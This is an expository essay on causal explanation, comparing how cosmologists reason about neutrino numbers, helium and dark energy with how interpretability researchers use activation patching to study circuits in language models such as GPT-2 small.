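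Measurements of helium have also improved. Yeh and colleagues' project used the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona to observe clouds of glowing gas in galaxies whose stars have made few heavy elements and therefore added little helium. The 15 clouds with the least oxygen give Y = 0.2458 ± 0.0013. The prediction for three types of neutrino is within one error bar of this value, while the prediction for four is almost ten error bars away. Using 33 clouds instead of 15 would raise the measured value only to 0.2464.

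The cosmic microwave background provides a separate estimate, because neutrinos also affected the expansion and the movement of the gas in the period before its release. Cosmologists usually state the result as N_eff, the effective number of neutrino types. It measures the density of all fast-moving particles other than light, in units of one type of neutrino. The three known types give 3.044, slightly more than 3 because neutrinos had not quite stopped interacting with other particles when electrons and positrons annihilated and heated the gas. Goldstein and Hill (2026), in *A 2% determination of N_eff*, compare and combine the evidence:

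| Evidence | N_eff |
|---|---|
| Microwave background and galaxy distances, 2025 analysis | 2.86 ± 0.13 |
| Helium and deuterium only | 2.976 ± 0.093 |
| Microwave background only, newest data | 2.89 ± 0.12 |
| Helium, deuterium, microwave background and galaxy distances | 2.990 ± 0.070 |

*Inside the Black Box of Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2026) puts the last error bar at the optimistic end of plausible estimates. Doubling it would still leave a fourth ordinary type of neutrino more than seven error bars away.

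Physicists at LEP counted the types of neutrino but did not change the number and observe the effect on helium, so their result doesn't by itself confirm the causal claim. Its agreement with the 1977 limit was also a weak test, since any number up to seven would have agreed. The recent helium measurements test the claim better. If one of the three known types, say the tau neutrino, had no effect on the expansion, the formula with N = 2 would predict a helium fraction of 0.231, more than eleven error bars below the measured value. Given LEP's count, the measured helium fraction is therefore evidence that all three known types contributed to the expansion. The claim about a fourth type assumes that it would have contributed in the same way.

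### Whether the number of types is a variable

Leconte-Chevillard argues that the formation of helium was a natural experiment that meets Woodward's conditions. X is the number of lepton families, Y is the amount of helium, and the intervention is whatever process fixed the number of families. That process affects Y only through X, and X affects Y through the density, the expansion rate and the ratio of neutrons to protons.

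Nobody observed that process, as Leconte-Chevillard acknowledges. But cosmologists already knew from physics that X affects Y, and were using that knowledge to learn the value of X. For that purpose, they only needed to describe a logically possible change in the number of families and calculate the result.

This describes the reasoning well, but "natural experiment" seems a misleading name for it. In the cholera study, Snow could compare houses with clean and dirty water. As far as anyone knows, the number of neutrino types has never varied, so physicists had to calculate the other half of the comparison. In reply to a similar objection, Leconte-Chevillard argues that many famous physics experiments had no control group, and that LEP is the right comparison. Physicists at LEP also inferred a fixed number from its effects, but they could change the beam energy and repeat the collisions millions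 of times, which let them check how the Z behaves.

It is also debatable whether the number of neutrino types could change, since it seems to belong to the laws of nature and not to the state of the universe. This is no problem for a setting intervention. It might be one for the possibility-constrained version of Woodward's account, since one may doubt that a universe with different particles would be the same universe. But the case is more like the moon example than like turning a raven into a kitten, because well-tested theory implies what a fourth neutrino would do once we specify its mass and interactions. A fourth neutrino of the ordinary kind would come with a heavy charged partner, but the partner would have decayed long before freeze-out and hardly affected the amount of helium.

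Replacing the number of types with N_eff avoids most of the difficulty. The density of fast-moving particles is a condition of the universe that ordinary physical processes can change. For instance, if an unknown heavy particle had decayed into light ones after the helium formed, N_eff would have been higher by the time of the microwave background. Goldstein and Hill find no sign of such a change. On either version of the account, it is clear what it means to say that a higher density of these particles in the first minutes would have produced more helium.

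### Other ways to produce the same helium

The amount of helium also depends on how long a free neutron lives on average, τ, and on the strength of gravity, G. Yeh and colleagues' formula includes both:

Y = 0.2467 × (N/3)^0.163 × (τ/878.3 s)^0.733 × (G/G₀)^0.363,

where G₀ is the present value. Four types of neutrino and a neutron lifetime of 824 seconds would give the same helium as three types and 878 seconds. Cosmologists call this a parameter degeneracy, meaning that different combinations of values fit the same data.

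Laboratory experiments rule out a neutron lifetime of 824 seconds, but different methods give different values. De Baerdemaeker reports 877.7 seconds from experiments that trap neutrons in a "bottle" and 886.3 from those that count decays along a beam. By the formula, this difference changes the predicted helium fraction by 0.0018, which is more than the error in the measured fraction and has the same effect as 0.13 of a neutrino type. That is far too little to hide a fourth type, but cosmologists now also use helium to look for more exotic particles, and Goldstein and Hill's limit on any excess in N_eff is smaller than that, at 0.107.

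*Big Bang nucleosynthesis and physics beyond the Standard Model*, a 1996 review, described an "understandable reluctance" among experimentalists to give cosmological limits the same standing as repeatable, controlled experiments. De Baerdemaeker thinks there is reason for caution because a cosmological limit inherits errors from every field that contributed to the model, including the nuclear physics that supplied the value of the neutron lifetime. De Baerdemaeker does not accept Hacking's reason, that astronomers only observe, since observations of solar neutrinos led physicists to the idea that neutrinos change type. Collider physicists also depend on models, so De Baerdemaeker regards the difference as a practical one of scale, and perhaps not one of principle.

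Loverde, Saravanan and Weiner (2026), in *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck*, use helium to estimate the neutron lifetime instead of using the lifetime to predict helium. Their result agrees with the bottle experiments and is 2.4 standard deviations below the beam experiments. This is legitimate, but it assumes the standard account of how helium formed, so anyone who chooses a lifetime this way can't then treat the same helium data as independent evidence for that account.

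No laboratory can measure how strong gravity was in the first few minutes after the Big Bang. Four types of neutrino would have produced the same amount of helium as three if gravity had then been 12 per cent weaker. Measuring deuterium does little to distinguish these possibilities, because the extra neutrino and the weaker gravity both act through the expansion rate. By Yeh and colleagues' formula, the two changes together would alter the deuterium abundance by only about 1 per cent, and the prediction is uncertain by about 3 per cent. LEP's count of neutrino types is more useful. If there are three types, the helium measurement implies that gravity was as strong then as it is now, to within a few per cent.

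In 1969 the Soviet physicist Viktoriy Shvartsman pointed out that a large excess of electron neutrinos over their antiparticles would have reduced the helium directly, because electron neutrinos turn neutrons into protons. The excess would also have increased the helium by raising the density and speeding up the expansion, so the two effects could cancel, like the two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis. Additional types of neutrino would have affected the helium only through the expansion, because they would not have taken part in these reactions. But the standard calculation assumes that electron neutrinos and their antiparticles were almost equally common.

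### What it costs to have only one universe

Cosmologists can test some of these assumptions against the microwave background, but they have only one sky to measure. They divide the background's pattern of warm and cool spots into components labelled by a number ℓ, each made up of patches about 180/ℓ degrees across. Their theories predict only the average strength of each component, C_ℓ, over all the skies that the same physical process could have produced, not where the spots are in our sky.

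Our sky supplies 2ℓ + 1 independent numbers for each component, and their average square is the best estimate of C_ℓ. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the variance of each square is twice the square of its mean. Averaging 2ℓ + 1 of them leaves a relative uncertainty of

ΔC_ℓ / C_ℓ = √(2/(2ℓ + 1)).

This uncertainty is called cosmic variance. At ℓ = 2, cosmologists have only five numbers to work with, and the uncertainty is √(2/5), or 63 per cent. At ℓ = 1000 they have 2,001, and it falls to 3 per cent. Averaging over a hundred neighbouring values of ℓ around 1000 reduces it to about 0.3 per cent. A better telescope can't reduce it further, because the sky has a limited number of patches to measure.

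Cosmic variance therefore matters most for claims about the largest scales. A component at ℓ = 2 half as strong as a theory predicted would hardly count against the theory. The evidence about neutrinos and helium comes mainly from fine detail, where there are many patches. Treating the patches as repeated samples assumes that the same process operated in every direction. All the patches also come from a universe with the same number of neutrino types, so they can't show directly what effect a different number would have had.

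The fine detail also has a parameter degeneracy, between the amount of helium and N_eff. Before the light of the microwave background could travel freely, it leaked from warm regions into cooler ones and blurred the smallest spots. Helium nuclei captured their electrons earlier than hydrogen nuclei did, so more helium meant fewer free electrons, longer paths for the light and more blurring. A higher N_eff also increases the blurring, if we hold other well-measured features of the pattern fixed. A universe with slightly more neutrinos and slightly less helium would therefore look almost the same. *Sensitivity of Next-Generation CMB Surveys to Neutrinos and Other Light Relics* (2026) explains that cosmologists can tell the two apart because neutrinos, unlike helium, travelled faster than the sound waves in the gas and slightly shifted the pattern those waves left.

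In current data, Loverde and colleagues find that the degeneracy raises the uncertainty in N_eff from 0.11 to 0.23 if the amount of helium can take any value. Cosmologists usually avoid this by calculating the amount of helium from the theory of how it formed. Loverde and colleagues used the telescope measurement instead and recovered the original precision, with N_eff = 3.02 ± 0.11.

Their estimate assumes nothing about nuclear reactions in the first few minutes, so it is a good check on the theory of those reactions. With about three types of neutrino, the theory predicts the amount of helium that astronomers observe. A large excess of electron neutrinos would probably have spoiled this agreement. But Loverde and colleagues caution that how closely such results match the three known types depends on which data sets one combines.

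### Why the expansion is accelerating

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter than expected, which implied that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The standard explanation is dark energy, an unknown component whose density stays constant as space expands. General relativity then gives the present acceleration as

(rate of change of ȧ)/a = H₀² (−Ω_m/2 + Ω_Λ),

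where H₀ is the present expansion rate and Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy in the total density. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7 the bracket is +0.55. If we keep the matter and remove the dark energy, it becomes −0.15 and the expansion slows down. Within this model, then, dark energy causes the acceleration in a clear interventionist sense. The dispute is about whether the model is right.

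The newest evidence comes largely from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, which maps millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early gas made galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light-years apart, on today's scale. By measuring how large this distance looks at different epochs, astronomers can work out how the universe expanded. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. DESI's analysis lets it vary according to

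w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, reports that DESI's second data release, combined with the microwave background, prefers a changing w by 3.1σ, where σ is one standard deviation. Adding exploding stars makes this 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 4.2σ result less than once in 30,000 attempts. The best fit for that catalogue has w₀ = −0.752 and w_a = −0.86. This implies that the density of dark energy rose until the universe was 71 per cent of its present size and has fallen by about 11 per cent since.

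The 4.2σ preference fell to 3.2σ after astronomers recalibrated the brightness of the stars in that catalogue, according to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026). Chance would produce a 3.2σ preference about once in 700 attempts. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for w with different catalogues and found preferences between 2.1σ and 3.7σ.

Other recent results still point towards a change in dark energy. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a larger supernova catalogue adds to the evidence. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of another major galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she was "very convinced" that the universe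 may be expanding differently than expected. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* calls the evidence a "dataset-dependent indication", which seems fairer while one recalibration can reduce its significance by a whole σ.

A small error elsewhere in the model can also make constant dark energy appear to change. Suppose matter makes up 0.30 of today's density and dark energy a constant 0.70, but an astronomer assumes 0.32 for matter and so infers 0.68 for dark energy. When the universe was half its present size, matter was eight times as dense, so the total was 8 × 0.30 + 0.70 = 3.10 times today's density. Subtracting 8 × 0.32 for matter leaves 0.54 for dark energy, which would seem to have grown by about a quarter since then. Bamonti notes that part of the change in dark energy suggested by DESI's results may come from a mismatch of this kind, because different methods give different densities of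 matter.

Even a well-established departure from the standard expansion history would not identify its cause. Bamonti separates the claim that the data disfavour the standard history from the claim that a changing component of the universe is responsible. For any such departure, theorists can construct a modified theory of gravity that reproduces the expansion history exactly without dark energy. They could therefore never distinguish between the two explanations by measuring the expansion alone more precisely.

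What would count as an intervention depends on whether dark energy is a real component. If it is, we can ask what would happen if there were less of it. If gravity instead differs from Einstein's theory, there is no such component to reduce, and w only describes how the modified gravity would look to someone who assumed Einstein was right. There is no similar dispute about what neutrinos are, or whether they were present when helium formed.

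The assumptions behind the two claims also differ in how well other evidence supports them. The helium claim mainly assumes that general relativity held in the first minutes, that nuclear reactions then went as they do in laboratories, that electron neutrinos did not greatly outnumber electron antineutrinos, and that the clouds astronomers observe have kept almost their original composition. Physicists have measured the reactions and the neutron lifetime in laboratories, and the number of neutrino types at LEP. For dark energy, astronomers assume that exploding stars of the same type had the same brightness at every epoch, after corrections, and that they know the length the sound waves left behind. To attribute the acceleration to dark energy, they must also assume that general relativity holds over billions of light-years. No laboratory has detected dark energy, so the claim does not yet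 have experimental support comparable to the LEP measurement of neutrino types.

The best prospect for distinguishing dark energy from modified gravity is to measure the growth of galaxy clusters as well as the expansion of the universe. Gravity pulls galaxies into clusters, and a modified theory of gravity can produce the same expansion history as dark energy while predicting a different rate of cluster growth. Existing data on cluster growth have not ruled out the modified theories, according to Bamonti, but the European space telescope Euclid is designed to measure both expansion and growth.

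## How activation patching intervenes on a neural network

Researchers can change one internal value of a neural network and run it again to see how the output changes, whereas cosmologists can only calculate how a fourth type of neutrino would have affected the amount of helium in the universe. Changing internal values in this way is a central method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what networks do by studying their internal parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field partly by its aim of producing causal explanations that evidence could prove false. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) cite Woodward's 2003 book for the kind of explanation they want, so it is fair to judge their experiments by his account.

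### Two prompts and a stored activation

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a score, or logit, for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. After "The Colosseum is in", the score for "Rome" should be high. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this prompt to explain the method. To find where a network handles the name of the landmark, a researcher can proceed as follows:

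1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the altered prompt).
2. Run the network on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
4. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the clean run. Let the network compute everything that follows as usual.
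5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.
6. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

Suppose the logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris", is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the altered one. A logit difference of 3.0 makes "Rome" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Paris". At −1.0, "Paris" is 2.7 times as probable as "Rome". If the logit difference after patching is 2.0, the patch has recovered

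(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4,

or 75 per cent of the gap. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses this score and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The scores for different activations don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If an early activation affects the output by way of a later one, patching either of them can recover the same 75 per cent.

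The altered prompt determines what the experiment tests. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests for the landmark, because the language and grammar stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that someone studying how the network represents the language could instead use the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying from the altered run into the clean one to see which patches spoil the right answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose A, B and C are components that are all active in the clean run and inactive in the altered one. If C needs both A and B to be active, restoring A alone in the altered run leaves C inactive, but copying A's inactive state into the clean run switches C off. If C needs only one of them, restoring A switches C on, but inactivating A in the clean run has no effect on C because B is still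 active. The second arrangement resembles the geneticists' backup genes, and patching in both directions helps to distinguish it from the first.

### Whether a patch meets Woodward's conditions

A neural network can be written as a causal model. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), the components are the nodes of a causal graph and the connections between them are its arrows. Asiaee gives the equations for a small network:

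H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. The input is exogenous and everything else is endogenous. These are equations of Pearl's kind without the term U for omitted influences, because the model omits nothing. To patch H₁ is to delete its equation and write in the stored value.

To apply Woodward's conditions, let the intervention I be the instruction that overwrites an activation, X the activation (no longer the input) and Y the logit difference. M1 requires I to override whatever set X before, as the nail through the barometer's dial did. The network may still compute the old value from the prompt, but the program discards it before any later component can use it.

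Under Woodward's condition M2, an intervention I on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Treating a patient can violate this condition, because the patient may respond to being treated as well as to the treatment itself. No part of a network responds to the act of patching. The patching instruction changes some numbers at one place in the computer's memory and affects later layers only through those numbers.

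M3 forbids any cause of I from affecting Y by another route. The researcher chose two prompts that share most of their words, and that choice influences both the stored value and, through the rest of the altered prompt, the output. This would matter if the researcher compared patched runs on some sentences with unpatched runs on others. But the experiment compares two runs on the same altered prompt, one with the patch and one without, so the shared words can't explain the difference between them.

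M4 requires the other causes of Y to keep their values unless they lie on the path from X to Y. Earlier layers are computed before the patch, and components parallel to the patched one do not take its output as input, so both keep exactly the same values. Later components may change, but only because they receive the patched value directly or indirectly, which M4 allows. The researcher can check this by comparing the stored values from the two runs.

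A patch therefore meets all four conditions for an intervention on the activation itself, whatever that activation represents. It is a setting intervention that somebody actually carries out, so it also meets the stricter requirement, which some people impose, that interventions be possible. In the example, with the altered prompt as the background circumstances, replacing the activation's value with the stored one raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 2.0, an increase of 3.0.

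### Repetition, access and choice of site

A network's calculation is deterministic, so a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch and attribute the whole difference in output to the patch. For one prompt, this needs no control group or random assignment. Few experiments can measure an effect this directly. A doctor who gives a patient a drug never learns how the same patient would have done without it, which is why medical trials compare groups.

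Claims about prompts in general still require a sample. To find the average recovery to within ε with probability 1 − δ, Asiaee's simplest formula requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen cases. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, that is 738 pairs of prompts. Researchers who keep checking the average and stop when it looks good need a stricter formula, which Asiaee also supplies.

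Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with the weather, brains and economies, and note that researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". This requires the network's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but most outside researchers can't get those of the leading companies' strongest models.

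Researchers can also choose where to intervene. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On a prompt of 15 tokens (words or fragments of words), that makes 2,160 combinations of head and position, and a researcher can patch every one of them. Each patch takes another run, which becomes expensive in larger networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

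ΔM ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

where M is the measured output, a the activation's present value and a′ the value the researcher would copy in. If an activation would rise by 0.5 and the output rises by 4 for each unit of activation, the predicted effect is 2. The derivatives for all activations come from a single backward calculation through the network. Because the formula treats the network as if it were linear, it only predicts what a patch would do, and an actual patch can check the prediction. The same review applies ordinary patching to a network that classifies sounds, to find which of its modules make it label a recording as a vacuum cleaner.

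### Direct effects, total effects and ablation

Patching a component changes everything later in the network that depends on it, so it measures the component's total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which applies patching to the language model Chinchilla, illustrates how to measure a direct effect instead, using an example in which component A affects B both directly and through C. The researcher changes only the value that passes directly from A to B and lets C receive A's original value.

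Suppose the logit difference on a clean prompt is 3.0. Patching A from the altered run lowers it to 0.5, a total effect of −2.5. Patching A while keeping C at its original value lowers it only to 2.0, so the direct effect, in Woodward's sense, is −1.0. If the effects add, the remaining −1.5 passes through C. Holding C fixed takes one more instruction in a network, whereas holding an intermediate variable fixed is often hard in medicine.

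Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "path patching" in *Interpretability in the Wild* for a procedure that measures how one attention head influences another part of the network. They store the activations from both prompts, then rerun the original prompt with the chosen head patched and all other heads frozen at their original values. During this run they record the input that the receiving part would get. In a final run they replace only that input with the recorded one and let everything after it respond normally.

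They freeze the attention heads but not the feed-forward modules, which process each position of the text separately. An influence that passes from a head through a feed-forward module to the output therefore counts as direct. This is legitimate, but whether an influence is direct again depends on the choice of variables, as it did for the birth control pill.

Ablation, an older way to test a component, resembles how neuroscientists infer a brain region's function from the effects of damage to it. In zero ablation, the researcher replaces an activation with zeros, and in mean ablation, with its average over many prompts. Like patching, both can be interventions on the activation under Woodward's conditions, but they make a different comparison. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry the information that the text is English, concerns the Colosseum and states a location. Zeroing one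 of them may remove all of this, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark.

The narrower comparison also misses components that do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between the two can find components that distinguish the leaders, but not a component that makes the answer a country. Ablation could reveal that component.

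### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. They gave the network unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the network's logit for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases.

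One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do something like this. For the altered prompts, they kept each sentence's grammar but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found that only a few heads, in the last layers, had a large direct effect. Three of these heads attended mainly to "Mary" and raised the score of whatever name they attended to. To test whether the three heads copied names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

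The next step was to find what made these heads attend to "Mary". Path patching into the part of their calculation that determines where they attend picked out four earlier heads. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the later heads attended more to "John". Two further rounds led back to the heads that detect the repetition. The result was a circuit of 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
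|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | Do the same by using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
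| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name mover heads are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they disabled all three name mover heads. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads compensated.

Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name, "John", or the position where it first occurred. In an altered sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the store", "John" is still the repeated name, but it first occurs where "Mary" does in the original. They copied the four heads' outputs from sentences like this into runs on the originals. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the network now scored "John" above "Mary" on average.

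Changing the name but not the position had less effect. With a random name the logit difference was 2.45, and with the two names exchanged it was 1.77. Reversing both signals gave −3.16. A simple formula fits these results to within about 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the exchanged name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. In ordinary sentences the two signals always agree, so observing the network's answers could not have separated their effects.

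To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The remaining heads produced 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference. When they also removed heads from inside the circuit, the circuit and the full network behaved alike for most of the combinations they tried, but a deliberate search found combinations for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. The circuit therefore captures most of the behaviour on these sentences but leaves out components that can contribute to it.

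The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the network picks the right name by detecting repetition, repeating the right name should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, only 0.4 per cent were wrong, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

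### Later tests and larger models

The circuit is now a standard test case for new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the right answer is a single token, the names and places can be varied in a controlled way, and earlier work allows comparison. Asiaee tested the statistical method for recovery scores on circuits for the same task. But the circuit is so well known that a model may already know about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name mover and S-inhibition heads, although it credits the work to Anthropic rather than to Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. Anyone who uses the circuit to test whether an AI agent can discover mechanisms by experiment has to rule out that the agent already knew the answer.

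Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched four open-weight models to study what happens when a program does something different from what its comments or names suggest. Each model has seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. The researchers wrote 45 short Python programs, each in three versions. The code and its description agreed in the first version. They changed the description in the second, for instance from "even" to "odd", and the code in the third, for instance from 0 to 1. The changed part kept the same number of tokens in each model, so all later positions matched across versions.

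The description often misled the models when they had to predict a program's output. To find out where in the network this happened, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream, a running total at each position that every layer adds to. They copied it between matching and conflicting versions of the prompt, in both directions, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the patches that shifted the answer were at the changed words. In middle layers, they were at a few positions between those words and the end of the prompt, and in late layers they were at the end, where the model produces its answer. When the models wrote tests for the programs instead, patches at parts of the test they had already written could also shift the result.

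This result is less detailed than the circuit in GPT-2 small. It shows at which layers and positions the information can change the answer, but not which heads move it there. Abdelsalam and colleagues present it as a way to narrow the search before path patching.

### From a patched activation to a simpler explanation

As Geiger and colleagues point out, a network's weights are already, in a sense, a complete causal description of it, but a description made of millions of numbers does not help anyone understand what the network is doing. Their theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simpler causal model is a faithful summary of the network. The two must agree on ordinary inputs and also respond in corresponding ways to corresponding interventions.

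Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* shows how to test an explanation of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result as S, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, S is 4 and the output is 9. For 4, 5, 6, S is 9 and the output is 15. If we process 1, 3, 5 but replace S with the 9 from the other input, the output under the proposed explanation is 9 + 5 = 14.

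Suppose we think a certain activation represents S. We run the network on 1, 3, 5, replace that activation with its value from the run on 4, 5, 6, and check whether the output is 9 + 5 = 14. If the activation instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. If it held the sum of all three, the output would be 15, and if the network did not use it, the output would stay at 9. All four networks add correctly on every ordinary input, so we need the intervention to tell them apart.

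Geiger and colleagues call this operation an interchange intervention and propose treating the term as a synonym for "activation patch". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the network's output matches the simple model's. They illustrate a perfect score with a small network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two verdicts. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, it answers "false". If we replace the first verdict with the one from an input whose first pair does not match, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true".

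With three shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. There are then 81² = 6,561 ways to patch one of the verdicts from another input and 81³ = 531,441 ways to patch both from two other inputs. The network and the simple model agree in every case. Trained networks rarely match a simple model this well, which is why Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction.

A variable in the simple model may be spread across several neurons in the network. Suppose two variables have the values 1 and 0, and the network rotates them by 20 degrees and stores the results, 0.94 and −0.34, in two neurons. Changing the second variable from 0 to 1 requires changing both neurons, to 1.28 and 0.60. If we overwrite only the second neuron with 0.60, the variables become 0.68 and 0.88, so we have changed both instead of just the second. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by undoing the rotation, replacing the variable,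 and rotating back. Researchers first have to find the right rotation, and some methods search for it by trying interventions.

In the same terms, the simple procedure for indirect objects has a variable for the position where the repeated name first occurred, and the four S-inhibition heads together correspond to this variable. Reversing it should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues' patch did this on average, but the resulting preference for "John" (a logit difference of −0.99) was much weaker than the original preference for "Mary" (3.55), because the heads' outputs still carried a signal to avoid the name "John". The network favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" only when they reversed both the position signal and the name signal. A simple model with both variables is therefore a better abstraction of these heads than one with position alone.

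## What an activation patching result leaves unsettled

When Wang and colleagues patched the activations of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, the network came to prefer the wrong name, so those activations affect the output. This does not show that the activations carry the position of the repeated name, or that the network uses them for this on ordinary prompts. A patch meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention on the activations it overwrites, but whether it is also an intervention on the position of a name depends on what those activations represent.

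### Which variable the patch changed

Researchers often patch only part of an activation. One can picture an activation's list of numbers as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature such as the position of a name may correspond to a direction in this space. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes only how far the activation extends in that direction:

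patched activation = original activation + (p′ − p)v,

where p is the original activation's extent along v and p′ is the extent in the run on the other prompt.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce the expected answer even if the network does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with an input x, three hidden units and an output y:

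h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The second patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ can affect the output, although neither unit does both. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

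They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, in a feed-forward module between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this module. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that searches for the direction whose patch best changes the network's answers as intended. They ran the same search on the residual stream and compared the results:

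| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward module | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the module | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

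Patching the whole module slightly widened the gap between the network's scores for the right and wrong names, yet patching one direction inside it cut that gap by almost half. A cut of 100 per cent would give the two names equal scores. Most of the direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot reach the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and the researchers regard it as a faithful representation of the name's position.

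In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, treat a patch that changes 4.2 per cent of the answers as a failure to find anything. They report success rates of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is about 1.6, enough to cut the odds on the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that three components with effects this large would together change the answer.

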